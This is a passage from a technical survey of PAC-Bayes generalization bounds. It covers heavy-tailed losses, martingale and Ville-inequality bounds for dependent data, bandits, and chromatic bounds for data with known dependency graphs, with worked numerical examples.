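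With the best $\lambda$, the gap is of order $n^{-(p-1)/p}$, the same exponent as for the truncation bounds and for the chi-squared bound with a lower moment. Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, proves bounds with this rate, written as $n^{-\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$ for a loss with a bounded moment of order $1+\epsilon$, where $0<\epsilon\le1$. The results include PAC-Bayes bounds, uniform bounds over a class of predictors, and information-theoretic bounds, with applications to Gibbs posteriors and to training algorithms that add noise at each step.

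An earlier paper, *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2025), obtains the same rate by changing the estimate. The tilted risk with parameter $\tau>0$ is $-\frac1\tau\ln\big(\frac1n\sum_ie^{-\tau\ell_i}\big)$. It reduces the influence of large losses and approaches the ordinary average as $\tau$ goes to zero. Aminian and his co-authors prove uniform and information-theoretic bounds for it and study its robustness to outliers in the training data.

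The amount of data needed increases quickly as $\epsilon$ falls. Halving the gap takes 32 times as much data at $\epsilon=0.25$ and 2,048 times as much at $\epsilon=0.1$.

A lower-order moment can give a tighter bound than a higher one, even when both are finite. Suppose the noise in the regression example follows a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom. The squared error then has finite moments only of order $p<1.5$, and $m_p$ goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1.5. With the same KL divergence, sample size and confidence as before, and a posterior close to the correct weight, the bound on the gap is about 1.36 at $p=1.4$ and 1.14 at $p=1.3$. The true risk is 3, so even the smaller bound is more than a third of the true risk after 10,000 independent samples.

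## Martingale bounds for data that arrive in sequence

The KL bounds for heavy-tailed losses in the previous section require independent samples. Their proofs multiply one factor per sample and use independence to show that the product has an expected value of at most 1. This also holds under a weaker condition, that each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything before it. Martingales provide such factors for data with any dependence.

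### A fair game

Suppose a gambler bets on tosses of a fair coin and may use all the results so far to choose her next stake. The growing record of results is a filtration, a sequence $\mathcal F_0,\mathcal F_1,\dots$ in which $\mathcal F_i$ contains everything known after step $i$. Her gain on the next toss is plus or minus the stake with equal probability, so its expected value given the past is zero. This makes the gain a martingale difference and her running total a martingale. The gains need not be independent. If she doubles her stake after every loss, the size of each gain depends on the earlier tosses, but its expected value given those tosses is still zero.

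If the casino takes a cut, a gambler's expected fortune after the next toss is at most her current fortune. A sequence with this property is called a supermartingale.

For data, $\mathcal F_i$ holds the first $i$ samples. Write $\mathbb{E}_{i-1}$ for the expected value given the first $i-1$ of them, as before, and let

$$D_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[\ell_i(\theta)]-\ell_i(\theta).$$

Once the past is known, $\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[\ell_i(\theta)]$ is just a number, so $\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[D_i(\theta)]=0$. This holds for any dependence between the samples and any drift, as long as the loss has a finite conditional mean. The sum of the differences is

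$$M_n(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^nD_i(\theta)=n\big(\tilde R_n(\theta)-r(\theta)\big),\qquad \tilde R_n(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[\ell_i(\theta)],$$

so a bound on $M_n$ is a bound on the average conditional risk $\tilde R_n$. For the spam message copied 10,000 times, every difference after the first is zero, so the average conditional risk is within $0.88/10{,}000$ of the empirical risk.

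### Bounded increments

Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits*, turned this observation into a PAC-Bayes bound. Let $V_n(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[D_i(\theta)^2]$ be the sum of the conditional variances. The theorem has two conditions:

- The differences are bounded, with $|D_i(\theta)|\le C_n$ for every predictor and every $i\le n$, where the limits $C_n$ are known in advance.
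- The tuning parameter $\eta_n$, also chosen in advance, is at most $1/C_n$.

Here $\eta$ multiplies a sum instead of an average, so it corresponds to $\lambda/n$ in the classical bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $n$ and all posteriors $\rho$,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\rho[M_n]\big|\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+2\ln(n+1)+\ln(2/\delta)}{\eta_n}+(e-2)\,\eta_n\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[V_n].$$

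Both conditions come from the inequality $e^x\le1+x+(e-2)x^2$, which holds only for $x\le1$. Setting $x=\eta D_i$ and taking the expectation given the past removes the linear term, so the factor $\exp(\eta D_i-(e-2)\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[D_i^2])$ has conditional expectation at most 1. Working backwards from the last sample to the first shows that the product of these factors also has expectation at most 1. The change of measure and Markov's inequality then prove the bound for a single $n$. A union bound that assigns failure probability $\delta/(n(n+1))$ to sample size $n$ extends it to all $n$ and produces the $2\ln(n+1)$ term.

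For 100 spam filters, 10,000 messages and 95% confidence, the gap with the best $\eta$ is at most 0.028 for a filter with an average conditional error of 12%, and at most 0.009 for one with an error of 1%, because the variance is smaller. The messages may depend on one another in any way. *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (2011), a companion paper, shows that the classical PAC-Bayes theorem for independent variables holds in the same form for martingales.

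Balsubramani (2015), in *PAC-Bayes Iterated Logarithm Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, replaced the $2\ln(n+1)$ with a term that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the variance. This is the smallest growth possible for a bound that covers all sample sizes. His proof averages over a random $\eta$ instead of fixing one. The theorem still needs bounded differences, so it doesn't cover unbounded losses such as squared errors on house prices.

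### Ville's inequality

Suppose the gambler starts with a fortune of 1, can never go into debt, and plays games that are fair or worse. By Markov's inequality, the probability that she has at least 20 after 1,000 rounds is at most 1/20. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability that she *ever* has at least 20 is also at most 1/20.

In the proof, she stops playing as soon as her fortune reaches 20. Stopping cannot make the game favourable, so her expected fortune at round $n$ is still at most 1. If her fortune has reached 20 by then, she still holds at least that much. The probability that it has reached 20 by round $n$ is therefore at most 1/20 for every $n$.

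Haddouche and Guedj (2022) use Ville's inequality in place of Markov's in *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses through Supermartingales*. They present this as new in PAC-Bayes, but Balsubramani had already used the same argument, stopping a non-negative supermartingale at the first moment his bound fails.

### Unbounded increments

To apply Ville's inequality, Haddouche and Guedj need a "fortune" for each predictor that is a supermartingale without any limit on the differences. They take it from a 2008 paper by Bernard Bercu and Abderrahmen Touati. It rests on an inequality that holds for every real $x$:

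$$e^{x-x^2/2}\le1+x+\frac{x^2}2.$$

(The logarithm of the right-hand side minus the exponent on the left is zero at $x=0$, and its derivative has the same sign as $x$.) With $x=\eta D_i$, averaging given the past removes the linear term again, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{i-1}\Big[e^{\eta D_i-\eta^2D_i^2/2}\Big]\le1+\frac{\eta^2}2\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[D_i^2]\le\exp\Big(\frac{\eta^2}2\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[D_i^2]\Big).$$

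Subtracting the observed square makes the bound on $x$ unnecessary, as in the coin-toss argument behind the variance term of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári.

Let $[M]_n=\sum_iD_i^2$ be the sum of the observed squares and $\langle M\rangle_n=\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[D_i^2]$ the sum of the conditional ones (the $V_n$ of the Bernstein bound). The main theorem fixes the prior, $\delta$ and $\eta>0$ in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $n$ and all $\rho$,

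$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\rho[M_n]\big|\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2/\delta)}{\eta}+\frac\eta2\,\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[[M]_n+\langle M\rangle_n\big].$$

For the proof, define the fortune of predictor $\theta$ as

$$W_n(\theta)=\exp\Big(\eta M_n(\theta)-\frac{\eta^2}2\big([M]_n(\theta)+\langle M\rangle_n(\theta)\big)\Big).$$

It starts at 1, and by the last inequality it is a supermartingale. The prior average $\mathbb{E}_\pi[W_n]$ is one too, because a prior fixed before the data allows the two averages to change places. By Ville's inequality, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[W_n]$ stays below $1/\delta$ for all $n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The change of measure then gives

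$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[M_n]-\frac{\eta^2}2\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[[M]_n+\langle M\rangle_n\big]\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta.$$

Running the argument again with $-\eta$, and half the failure probability for each sign, yields the theorem.

The conditional squares $\langle M\rangle_n$, like the fresh-data term of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, need an upper bound from outside the sample. For dependent data, that bound has to hold for every possible past. If a price model's errors are far larger in a market crash, a bound estimated from calm years is not valid.

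### The i.i.d. case

For i.i.d. data and a non-negative loss, the sum of the two squares at step $i$ is at most $\ell_i^2+m_2$, where $m_2$ is the raw second moment. The theorem then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2/\delta)}{\eta n}+\frac\eta2\,\mathbb{E}_\rho\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i^2+m_2\Big].$$

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that a 2015 theorem by Wang and co-authors already covered unbounded martingales at all sample sizes. It has smaller constants but adds $2\ln(n+1)$ to the numerator. Chugg and colleagues use Ville's inequality to keep the small constants without the $2\ln(n+1)$, so their bound has $\frac16([M]_n+2\langle M\rangle_n)$ in place of $\frac12([M]_n+\langle M\rangle_n)$. It relies on the inequality $e^{x-x^2/6}\le1+x+x^2/3$, which one can prove in the same way.

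The table compares these bounds on the earlier regression example with Student noise, where $n=10{,}000$, the KL divergence is 2.31 and both the observed and the expected squared losses average 25.1. The first three rows assume the best value of $\eta$.

| Bound | Gap at 95% confidence | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and co-authors | 0.35 | $\eta$ |
| Haddouche and Guedj | 0.25 | $\eta$ |
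| Chugg and colleagues (one-sided) | 0.16 | $\eta$ |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, without a parameter | 0.43 | nothing, but $n$ is fixed |
| Chugg and colleagues' supermartingale, averaged over $\eta$ | 0.19 | a rough scale for $\eta$ |

### Why $\eta$ cannot wait for the data

Each value of $\eta$ corresponds to a different gambler. Ville's inequality limits the probability that a given gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$, but with enough gamblers, at least one may well reach it. Choosing $\eta$ after seeing the data amounts to picking the luckiest gambler in hindsight, so the inequality for a single gambler does not cover that choice.

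With a fixed $\eta$ the gap also stops shrinking. In the regression example, Haddouche and Guedj's bound levels out at 0.12 however many samples arrive, because the variance term does not fall with $n$. They suggest keeping $\eta$ constant anyway and compare it to a constant step size in gradient descent. A constant $\eta$ makes sense for a training objective, but a certificate should become tighter with more data.

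Averaging over gamblers is a better remedy. If each holds a share of the initial fortune, their total fortune is still a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality applies to it. This is the method of mixtures from the previous section, and here it needs no independence. It loses little in the regression example, where a variance for $\eta$ that is ten times too large or too small gives 0.20 or 0.23 instead of 0.19. With a single $\eta$, a comparable error of a factor of about three in $\eta$ itself gives 0.28 instead of 0.16.

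For losses between 0 and 1, applying Hoeffding's lemma to each sample given the past gives a simpler supermartingale, $\exp(\eta M_n-\eta^2n/8)$. The next table uses it for the 100 spam filters at 95% confidence, with the fixed $\eta$ and the mixture both tuned for 10,000 messages. The bounds in the second column hold only for a sample size chosen in advance, while the others hold at all sample sizes at once.

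| Messages | One size only | Fixed $\eta$ | Mixture over $\eta$ | Union bound over every size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.107 | 0.079 | 0.105 |
| 10,000 | 0.0195 | 0.0195 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| 100,000 | 0.0062 | 0.0107 | 0.0072 | 0.0125 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0098 | 0.0024 | 0.0042 |

(The formula that Chugg and colleagues print for the mixture omits a factor of 2 in front of the KL divergence and $\ln(1/\delta)$. That is why they find it tighter than McAllester's bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The table uses the corrected formula.)

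Anyone who watches a certificate during training and stops when it looks good needs a time-uniform bound, because the stopping time depends on the data. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) makes this argument for models whose input distribution changes between training and use. It gets its guarantee from two union bounds, one over the sample sizes within each epoch and one over the epochs.

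Chugg and colleagues dismiss naive union bounds over time as too loose, while Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reply that Ville's inequality saves only a logarithmic term. Any high-probability bound becomes time-uniform if each sample size $n$ is assigned failure probability $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. In the table, the resulting gap is up to 1.8 times as wide as the mixture's. A better union bound, with one $\eta$ for each doubling of the sample size, gives 0.026 at 10,000 messages, so Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues are closer to right on this example. They add that the supermartingale approach matters mainly for dependent data, which a union bound over i.i.d. results does not cover.

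### Priors that follow the data

Haddouche and Guedj also allow the prior to change. At each step $i$ the learner may set a new prior $\pi_i$ using the samples before $i$, and any posteriors $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$ may follow. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $n$, the total conditional risk of the posteriors exceeds their total observed loss by at most

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i\|\pi_i)+\ln(1/\delta)}\eta+\frac\eta2\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho_i}\big[D_i^2+\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[D_i^2]\big].$$

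If the learner predicts with the prior itself, so that $\rho_i=\pi_i$, the KL terms vanish and only $\ln(1/\delta)$ remains. Otherwise the KL terms add up over the sequence. If every posterior has a KL divergence of 0.001 from its prior and the squares average 0.1056, the variance of a filter with 12% errors, then the bound on the average gap cannot fall below 0.02, even with unlimited data.

### A general recipe

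Chugg and colleagues noticed that many PAC-Bayes proofs follow the same pattern. For each predictor, find a process $U_n(\theta)$ whose exponential is a supermartingale with an initial expected value of at most 1. Average the exponentials under the prior, apply Ville's inequality, and change measure. The result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $n$ and $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[U_n]\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta.$$

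Deriving a new bound only requires checking an inequality for a single step. In each row of the next table, $U_n$ is the sum over the steps of $\eta D_i$ minus the amount in the second column.

| Assumption on the loss, given the past | Amount subtracted at step $i$ |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | $\eta^2/8$ |
| Differences of size at most $C$, and $\eta\le1/C$ | $(e-2)\,\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[D_i^2]$ |
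| Non-negative, finite second moment | $\frac12\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[\ell_i^2]$ |
| Finite variance | $\frac16\eta^2\,(D_i^2+2\,\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[D_i^2])$ |

The bound for a finite conditional second moment was new. It uses the one-step inequality $e^{-u}\le1-u+u^2/2$ for $u\ge0$, which also gave the one-sided bound for independent samples in the previous section. The gap of 0.16 in the regression example therefore also holds for dependent data if the conditional second moments, averaged over the steps and the posterior, are at most 25.1.

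The parameter may also vary from step to step, as long as $\eta_i$ depends only on earlier samples. If the conditional risk is the same at every step, a decreasing $\eta_i$ makes the gap shrink to zero. If the conditional risk changes, the theorem bounds an average of the conditional risks that gives more weight to early samples. For a hospital whose error rate is rising, that average is even further below next year's rate than the unweighted average is.

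Some classical bounds, such as the Langford–Seeger bound, compare the two risks through a curved function and do not fit this pattern. For these, Chugg and colleagues use a version of Ville's inequality for processes that tend to grow in reverse time. This method requires a fixed loss function and exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the samples carries no information, so it does not help with time series. It also adds a term of order $\ln\ln n$, about 5.8 at $n=10{,}000$.

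### Losses with infinite variance

Chugg and colleagues leave open whether a time-uniform PAC-Bayes bound exists when only a $p$-th moment with $p$ between 1 and 2 is finite. They note that Hongjian Wang and Aaditya Ramdas have suitable supermartingales, but these do not lead to a closed formula for the risk. For the simpler task of estimating a mean, *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (2024) credits Wang and Ramdas with a method that handles infinite variance and martingale dependence together. *Time-Uniform Confidence Spheres for Means of Random Vectors* (2023) estimates mean vectors by applying the PAC-Bayes approach to truncated observations.

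No published paper appears to have solved the problem as stated, but existing results cover much of it. For i.i.d. data, the truncation bound of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues allows any $p>1$ at a fixed sample size, and their union bound makes it time-uniform with an extra logarithmic term.

For dependent data and non-negative losses, which is the setting Chugg and colleagues assume, an inequality from the previous section is enough. Since $e^{-u}\le1-u+u^p/2$ for $u\ge0$ and $p$ between 1.3 and 2 (with a larger constant for smaller $p$), the recipe works with $\frac12\eta^p\,\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[\ell_i^p]$ subtracted at each step. This gives, for all $n$ and $\rho$,

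$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[\tilde R_n]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]+\frac{\eta^{p-1}}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[\ell_i^p]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta n}.$$

This bound limits how far the risk can exceed the empirical risk. Bounding how far the empirical risk can exceed the risk is harder, because a single very large loss can push the average far above the risk. A logarithmic dependence on $1/\delta$ in that direction would need an estimate other than the plain average.

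### The chain that rarely switches

Martingale bounds do not widen when the data become more dependent, because the risk they bound changes with the data. For example, the chain from the section on the four risks has a long-run risk of 12%, but its conditional risk is 5.35% after a calm step and 38.6% after a crisis step. For one rule fixed in advance and 10,000 steps, the martingale bound at 95% confidence allows a gap of 0.0122, the same as for independent data.

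This guarantee is correct for the average conditional risk, which depends on the share of the sample spent in crisis. If that share was 15%, for example, the average is 10.3%. Over 10,000 steps, the share has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points around its long-run value of 20%. If the empirical risk plus 1.22 points is used as an upper bound on the long-run risk, it fails about 9% of the time, rather than the stated 5%.

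If both switches are a hundred times rarer, calm spells last 10,000 steps on average and the long-run risk stays at 12%. A sample of 10,000 steps then has a 29% probability of containing no crisis. In that case the empirical risk is about 5% and the certificate is about 6.2%. The certificate is valid, because the average conditional risk in such a sample is 5.0%, but it is only about half the long-run risk. No martingale argument can fix this, because the sample contains no information about crises. A bound on the long-run risk needs an assumption about how quickly the influence of the chain's current state decays.

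### Multi-armed bandits

In some problems the average conditional risk is the natural target, because the learner's choices create the dependence. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses one of $K$ actions ("arms") and sees only that arm's reward. Even if each arm's rewards are independent, the observations are not, because past rewards influence her later choices.

Seldin and colleagues developed their bound for this problem. Let $p_i(a)$ be the probability of choosing arm $a$ in round $i$. The estimate of that arm's reward is the observed reward divided by $p_i(a)$ if she chose the arm, and zero otherwise. Given the past, its expected value is the arm's true mean reward, so the errors are martingale differences. If every arm always has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the conditional variance for the difference between two arms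 is at most $2/\varepsilon$ per round. With a uniform prior over the arms, the regret of any distribution over arms (how much less it earns per round than the best arm) then differs from its estimate by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2(e-2)\big(\ln K+2\ln(n+1)+\ln(2/\delta)\big)}{n\varepsilon}}$$

for all sufficiently large $n$ at once. An earlier version without the variance term was worse by a factor of order $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

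The resulting guarantee on total regret grows like $K^{1/3}n^{2/3}$, while other methods achieve about $\sqrt{Kn}$. Seldin and colleagues suspected that their variance bound was too crude and tested it on two arms with reward probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. They ran EXP3, which chooses each arm with a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated reward, for 10,000 rounds in 1,000 games and for ten million rounds in 100 games. The cumulative variance settled at about 0.66 times $2Kn$, and a variance of $2Kn$ would justify a regret of order $\sqrt{Kn}$. EXP3 matched or beat UCB1, a standard algorithm, for roughly the first two million rounds and did worse after that. These results support their conjecture for one easy problem but do not prove it.

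Haddouche and Guedj extend the result to unbounded rewards whose second moment is at most $C$. Their bound on the same difference is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{C\,(1+2K/\delta)\,\big(\ln K+\ln(4/\delta)\big)}{n\varepsilon}}.$$

The printed theorem omits $C$, which the proof includes. The theorem holds only for a single $n$. The factor $2K/\delta$ comes from applying Markov's inequality to the observed squares, separately for each arm. For two arms, each chosen half the time, with $C=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.57. The bound from Seldin and colleagues, which is for rewards between 0 and 1, is 0.16. Haddouche and Guedj call their treatment of the observed squares naive and leave a better one as an open question.

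The bound for non-negative losses with a finite conditional second moment does not use the observed squares. Applied to the weighted rewards in this example, it shows that no arm's true mean exceeds its estimate by more than 0.038. It does not limit how far an estimate can exceed the true mean, and comparing two arms requires both limits. A single huge reward on a rarely chosen arm can make that arm's estimate far too high.

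### Recent experiments

Two papers from the summer of 2026 build on the same supermartingales. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) studies a forecaster who draws one expert at random in each round and follows that expert's advice. The random draws add another martingale, whose contribution to the bound does not depend on the posterior. The guarantee holds at all times without a union bound.

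*Information on trajectories* (2026) tests a martingale certificate on a deep neural network, changing only the prior while keeping the data, the classifier and the martingale fixed. The certificate is vacuous with an uninformed prior and tight with a prior centred on the network's pretrained weights. The paper also identifies the slack from the change of measure as the KL divergence between the chosen posterior and the Gibbs distribution that would make the inequality exact. The experiment shows that a supermartingale cannot compensate for a prior far from the final network, but because only the prior varies, it does not measure how much dependence or heavy tails loosen the certificate.

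## Dependency graphs for data with known dependence

Martingale bounds do not limit the risk on a fresh sample independent of the training data. Bounding that risk requires some knowledge of how the training samples depend on one another. Sometimes we can tell which samples may be related from how the data was assembled. In a data set of chess games, for example, two games are related if they share a player.

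Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, derive PAC-Bayes bounds for data whose known dependence is described by a graph. They present their bounds as the first for non-i.i.d. data, but Catoni had already dropped the assumption of identical distribution, so the new part was allowing dependence. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, a survey of this approach, argue that in practice it is often much easier to tell whether two data points are dependent than to estimate how strongly.

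### A ring of five games

Suppose an organiser draws five chess players at random and seats them in a ring, and each plays both neighbours. This makes five games, numbered 1 to 5 around the ring. A rule predicts each result and incurs a loss of 0 or 1. Every game has the same distribution, but games 1 and 2 share a player, and if she is unwell the rule may fail on both.

The dependency graph of the five samples has one dot per game and a line between any two games that share a player, which makes it a pentagon. Games 1 and 3 have no player in common, so no line joins them. An independent set is a set of dots with no lines between them. In the pentagon, an independent set contains at most two games.

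A cover is a collection of independent sets that together contain every dot. The sets {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {5} cover the pentagon, and no cover of it has fewer than three sets. Covering a graph this way is the same as colouring its dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour, which is why the bounds are called chromatic.

Fractional membership does better. Take the five pairs {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {3, 5}, {4, 1} and {5, 2}, and give each a weight of 1/2. Every game belongs to exactly two pairs, so its weights add up to 1. In general, a proper exact fractional cover consists of independent sets $C_1,\dots,C_k$ with weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ between 0 and 1, such that

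$$\sum_{j:\,i\in C_j}w_j=1\quad\text{for every sample }i.$$

The fractional chromatic number $\chi^*$ is the smallest total weight $w=\sum_jw_j$ of any such cover. For the pentagon it is 2.5, because there are five games to cover and each set contains at most two.

Computing $\chi^*$ is NP-hard in general, but it is easy to bound. It is at least the size of the largest group of samples that are all linked to one another, and at most one more than the largest number of links any sample has. For example, if no sample is linked to more than nine others, $\chi^*$ is at most 10.

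### The bound and its effective sample size

Write $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ for the KL divergence between two coins, as in the Langford–Seeger bound. The theorem takes the 0–1 loss and $n$ samples with the same distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\big)\le\frac{\chi^*}n\left[\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{n+\chi^*}{\delta\chi^*}\right].$$

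Now set $N=n/\chi^*$. The fraction $(n+\chi^*)/\chi^*$ equals $N+1$, so the right-hand side is

$$\frac1N\left[\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{N+1}\delta\right].$$

This is exactly the Langford–Seeger bound for $N$ i.i.d. samples, so $N$ is the effective sample size. For 10,000 games in 2,000 separate rings, $N$ is 4,000. Ordinary colouring, which uses three whole groups, would give 3,333.

### The proof

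For any proper exact fractional cover with groups $C_j$ and weights $w_j$, let $r_j(\theta)$ be the average loss of predictor $\theta$ on the samples in $C_j$. The weights of the groups containing each sample sum to 1, so $\sum_jw_j|C_j|=n$, and the empirical risk is a weighted average of the $r_j(\theta)$ with weights $w_j|C_j|/n$.

**Inside a group** the samples are i.i.d., so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. This gives

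$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{|C_j|\,\mathrm{kl}(r_j\|R)}\big]\le|C_j|+1.$$

The expectation is a sum over the $|C_j|+1$ possible numbers of errors. In the term for $s$ errors, the exponential cancels the true error rate and leaves the probability of $s$ errors when the error rate is $s/|C_j|$. This probability is at most 1.

**Across groups**, average these exponentials with weights $w_j/w$. The expected value of the average is at most

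$$\frac1w\sum_jw_j\big(|C_j|+1\big)=\frac nw+1.$$

The groups may depend on each other in any way here, since the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. Markov's inequality and the change of measure then work as in the classical proof, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\frac nw\sum_j\frac{w_j|C_j|}n\,\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[\mathrm{kl}(r_j\|R)\big]\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{n/w+1}\delta.$$

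We recombine using the joint convexity of $\mathrm{kl}$, which implies that the weighted average on the left is at least $\mathrm{kl}(\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]\|\mathbb{E}_\rho[R])$. Choosing the cover with $w=\chi^*$ gives the theorem.

Ralaivola and colleagues also prove a more general version with a separate posterior for each group. They suggest training on each group separately and predicting with a mixture of the results, but they do not test this method.

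The same grouping can be used to bound the exponential moment for other losses between 0 and 1. Janson (2004), in *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables*, used fractional covers to extend Hoeffding's inequality to dependent variables. His argument gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(R-r)}]\le e^{\lambda^2\chi^*/(8n)}$, so Catoni's bound holds with $n/\chi^*$ in place of $n$. The samples can have different distributions, in which case $R$ is the average marginal risk.

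### Ranking

Pairing up independent items produces samples with a known dependency graph. Suppose we draw $\ell$ documents independently, each with a relevance score. A ranking rule takes two documents and predicts which one has the higher score. Its empirical risk is the fraction of the $\ell(\ell-1)$ ordered pairs that it gets wrong. Two pairs are dependent if they share a document.

A sports league solves the covering problem. In each round of a round-robin schedule every team plays once, so no two matches in a round share a team. For even $\ell$, all the matches fit into $\ell-1$ rounds of $\ell/2$ matches each. Ordered pairs need each round twice, once in each direction, which makes $2(\ell-1)$ groups. For any $\ell$, Ralaivola and colleagues build a fractional cover from all $\ell!$ orderings of the documents, with total weight

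$$\frac{\ell(\ell-1)}{\lfloor\ell/2\rfloor}.$$

This value, which they call "rather tight", is exact because a group of disjoint pairs can contain at most $\lfloor\ell/2\rfloor$ pairs. The effective sample size is therefore $\lfloor\ell/2\rfloor$.

With 1,000 documents, 999,000 pairs count as 500 independent samples. For a choice among 100 ranking rules at 95% confidence, Janson's version gives a gap of 0.087. Treating the pairs as independent would give 0.002.

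The bound is no tighter than if we had kept 500 disjoint pairs and thrown the rest away. Ralaivola and colleagues prove that the average over all pairs fluctuates no more than the average over one group, but their bound does not shrink when the average over all pairs fluctuates less. In the worst case, using all the pairs gains nothing. For example, if the loss on a pair is the sum of one term for each of its two documents, the average over all 999,000 pairs equals the average over any 500 disjoint pairs that include every document.

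The graph approach also covers data in which people have compared only some of the pairs. By Vizing's theorem, if each document appears in at most $d$ comparisons, the comparisons can be split into at most $d+1$ groups so that no two comparisons in the same group share a document. Suppose each of the 1,000 documents appears in four comparisons, chosen before anyone sees the documents. The 2,000 comparisons then split into at most five groups, so the effective size is at least 400, which is at least 80% of the effective size with all 999,000 comparisons.

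A related measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that a scoring rule ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With $\ell^+$ positive and $\ell^-$ negative cases, there are $\ell^+\ell^-$ pairs, and $\chi^*$ is the larger of the two counts, so the effective sample size is the smaller. For 100 sick and 10,000 healthy patients, the million pairs have an effective sample size of 100. The graph depends on the sample because the counts do, so the proof fixes the labels first. If the failure probability is at most $\delta$ for every possible set of labels, it is at most $\delta$ overall.

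Ralaivola and colleagues point out that earlier bounds depend on $1/\ell^++1/\ell^-$, which is larger than their $1/\min(\ell^+,\ell^-)$. But it is at most twice as large, which happens when the classes are balanced, and it is only 1% larger for the 100 sick and 10,000 healthy patients.

### One edge among 10,000 samples

The fractional chromatic number can overstate the dependence. Suppose two of 10,000 messages come from the same sender and all the others are independent. The graph has only one edge, but its two ends need different colours, so $\chi^*=2$ and the effective sample size falls to 5,000. For the 100 spam filters, the gap rises from 0.0195 to 0.0276.

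Ralaivola and colleagues give this example and suggest dropping one of the two messages. The remaining 9,999 are independent, and the gap is 0.0195 again. Because the graph is known beforehand, one can choose the message to drop without looking at the data, and the choice adds nothing to the complexity term. They also prove a version that allows choosing which $k$ samples to leave out after seeing the data. It adds $\ln\binom nk$ to the complexity term. For one message out of 10,000 this is 9.2, more than the 7.6 that the KL divergence and the confidence parameter contribute together.

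We can keep all the data by merging the two messages and treating the sum of their losses as one loss between 0 and 2. Hoeffding's lemma then gives an exponent of $\lambda^2(n+2)/(8n^2)$, so the effective size is $n^2/(n+2)\approx9{,}998$.

### Pairwise independence is not enough

The paper's definition of the dependency graph has a gap. It puts an edge between two samples if and only if they are dependent as a pair, but the proof treats every independent set in the graph as an i.i.d. sample. This requires the samples in the set to be jointly independent, which pairwise independence does not guarantee.

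Toss four fair coins. They have 15 non-empty subsets, and each subset is one sample. Let a predictor fail on a sample if its subset shows an odd number of heads. Each failure has probability 1/2, and any two failures are independent of each other, so by the paper's definition the graph has no edges and $\chi^*=1$. For a single predictor fixed in advance and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem states that, with probability at least 95%,

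$$\mathrm{kl}(r\|\tfrac12)\le\frac{\ln(16/0.05)}{15}\approx0.385.$$

If all four coins land tails, the predictor makes no errors, and $\mathrm{kl}(0\|\frac12)=\ln2\approx0.693$. This happens with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, more than the 5% the theorem allows. With ten coins and 1,023 samples at $\delta=10^{-5}$, the bound fails almost 100 times as often as the theorem allows.

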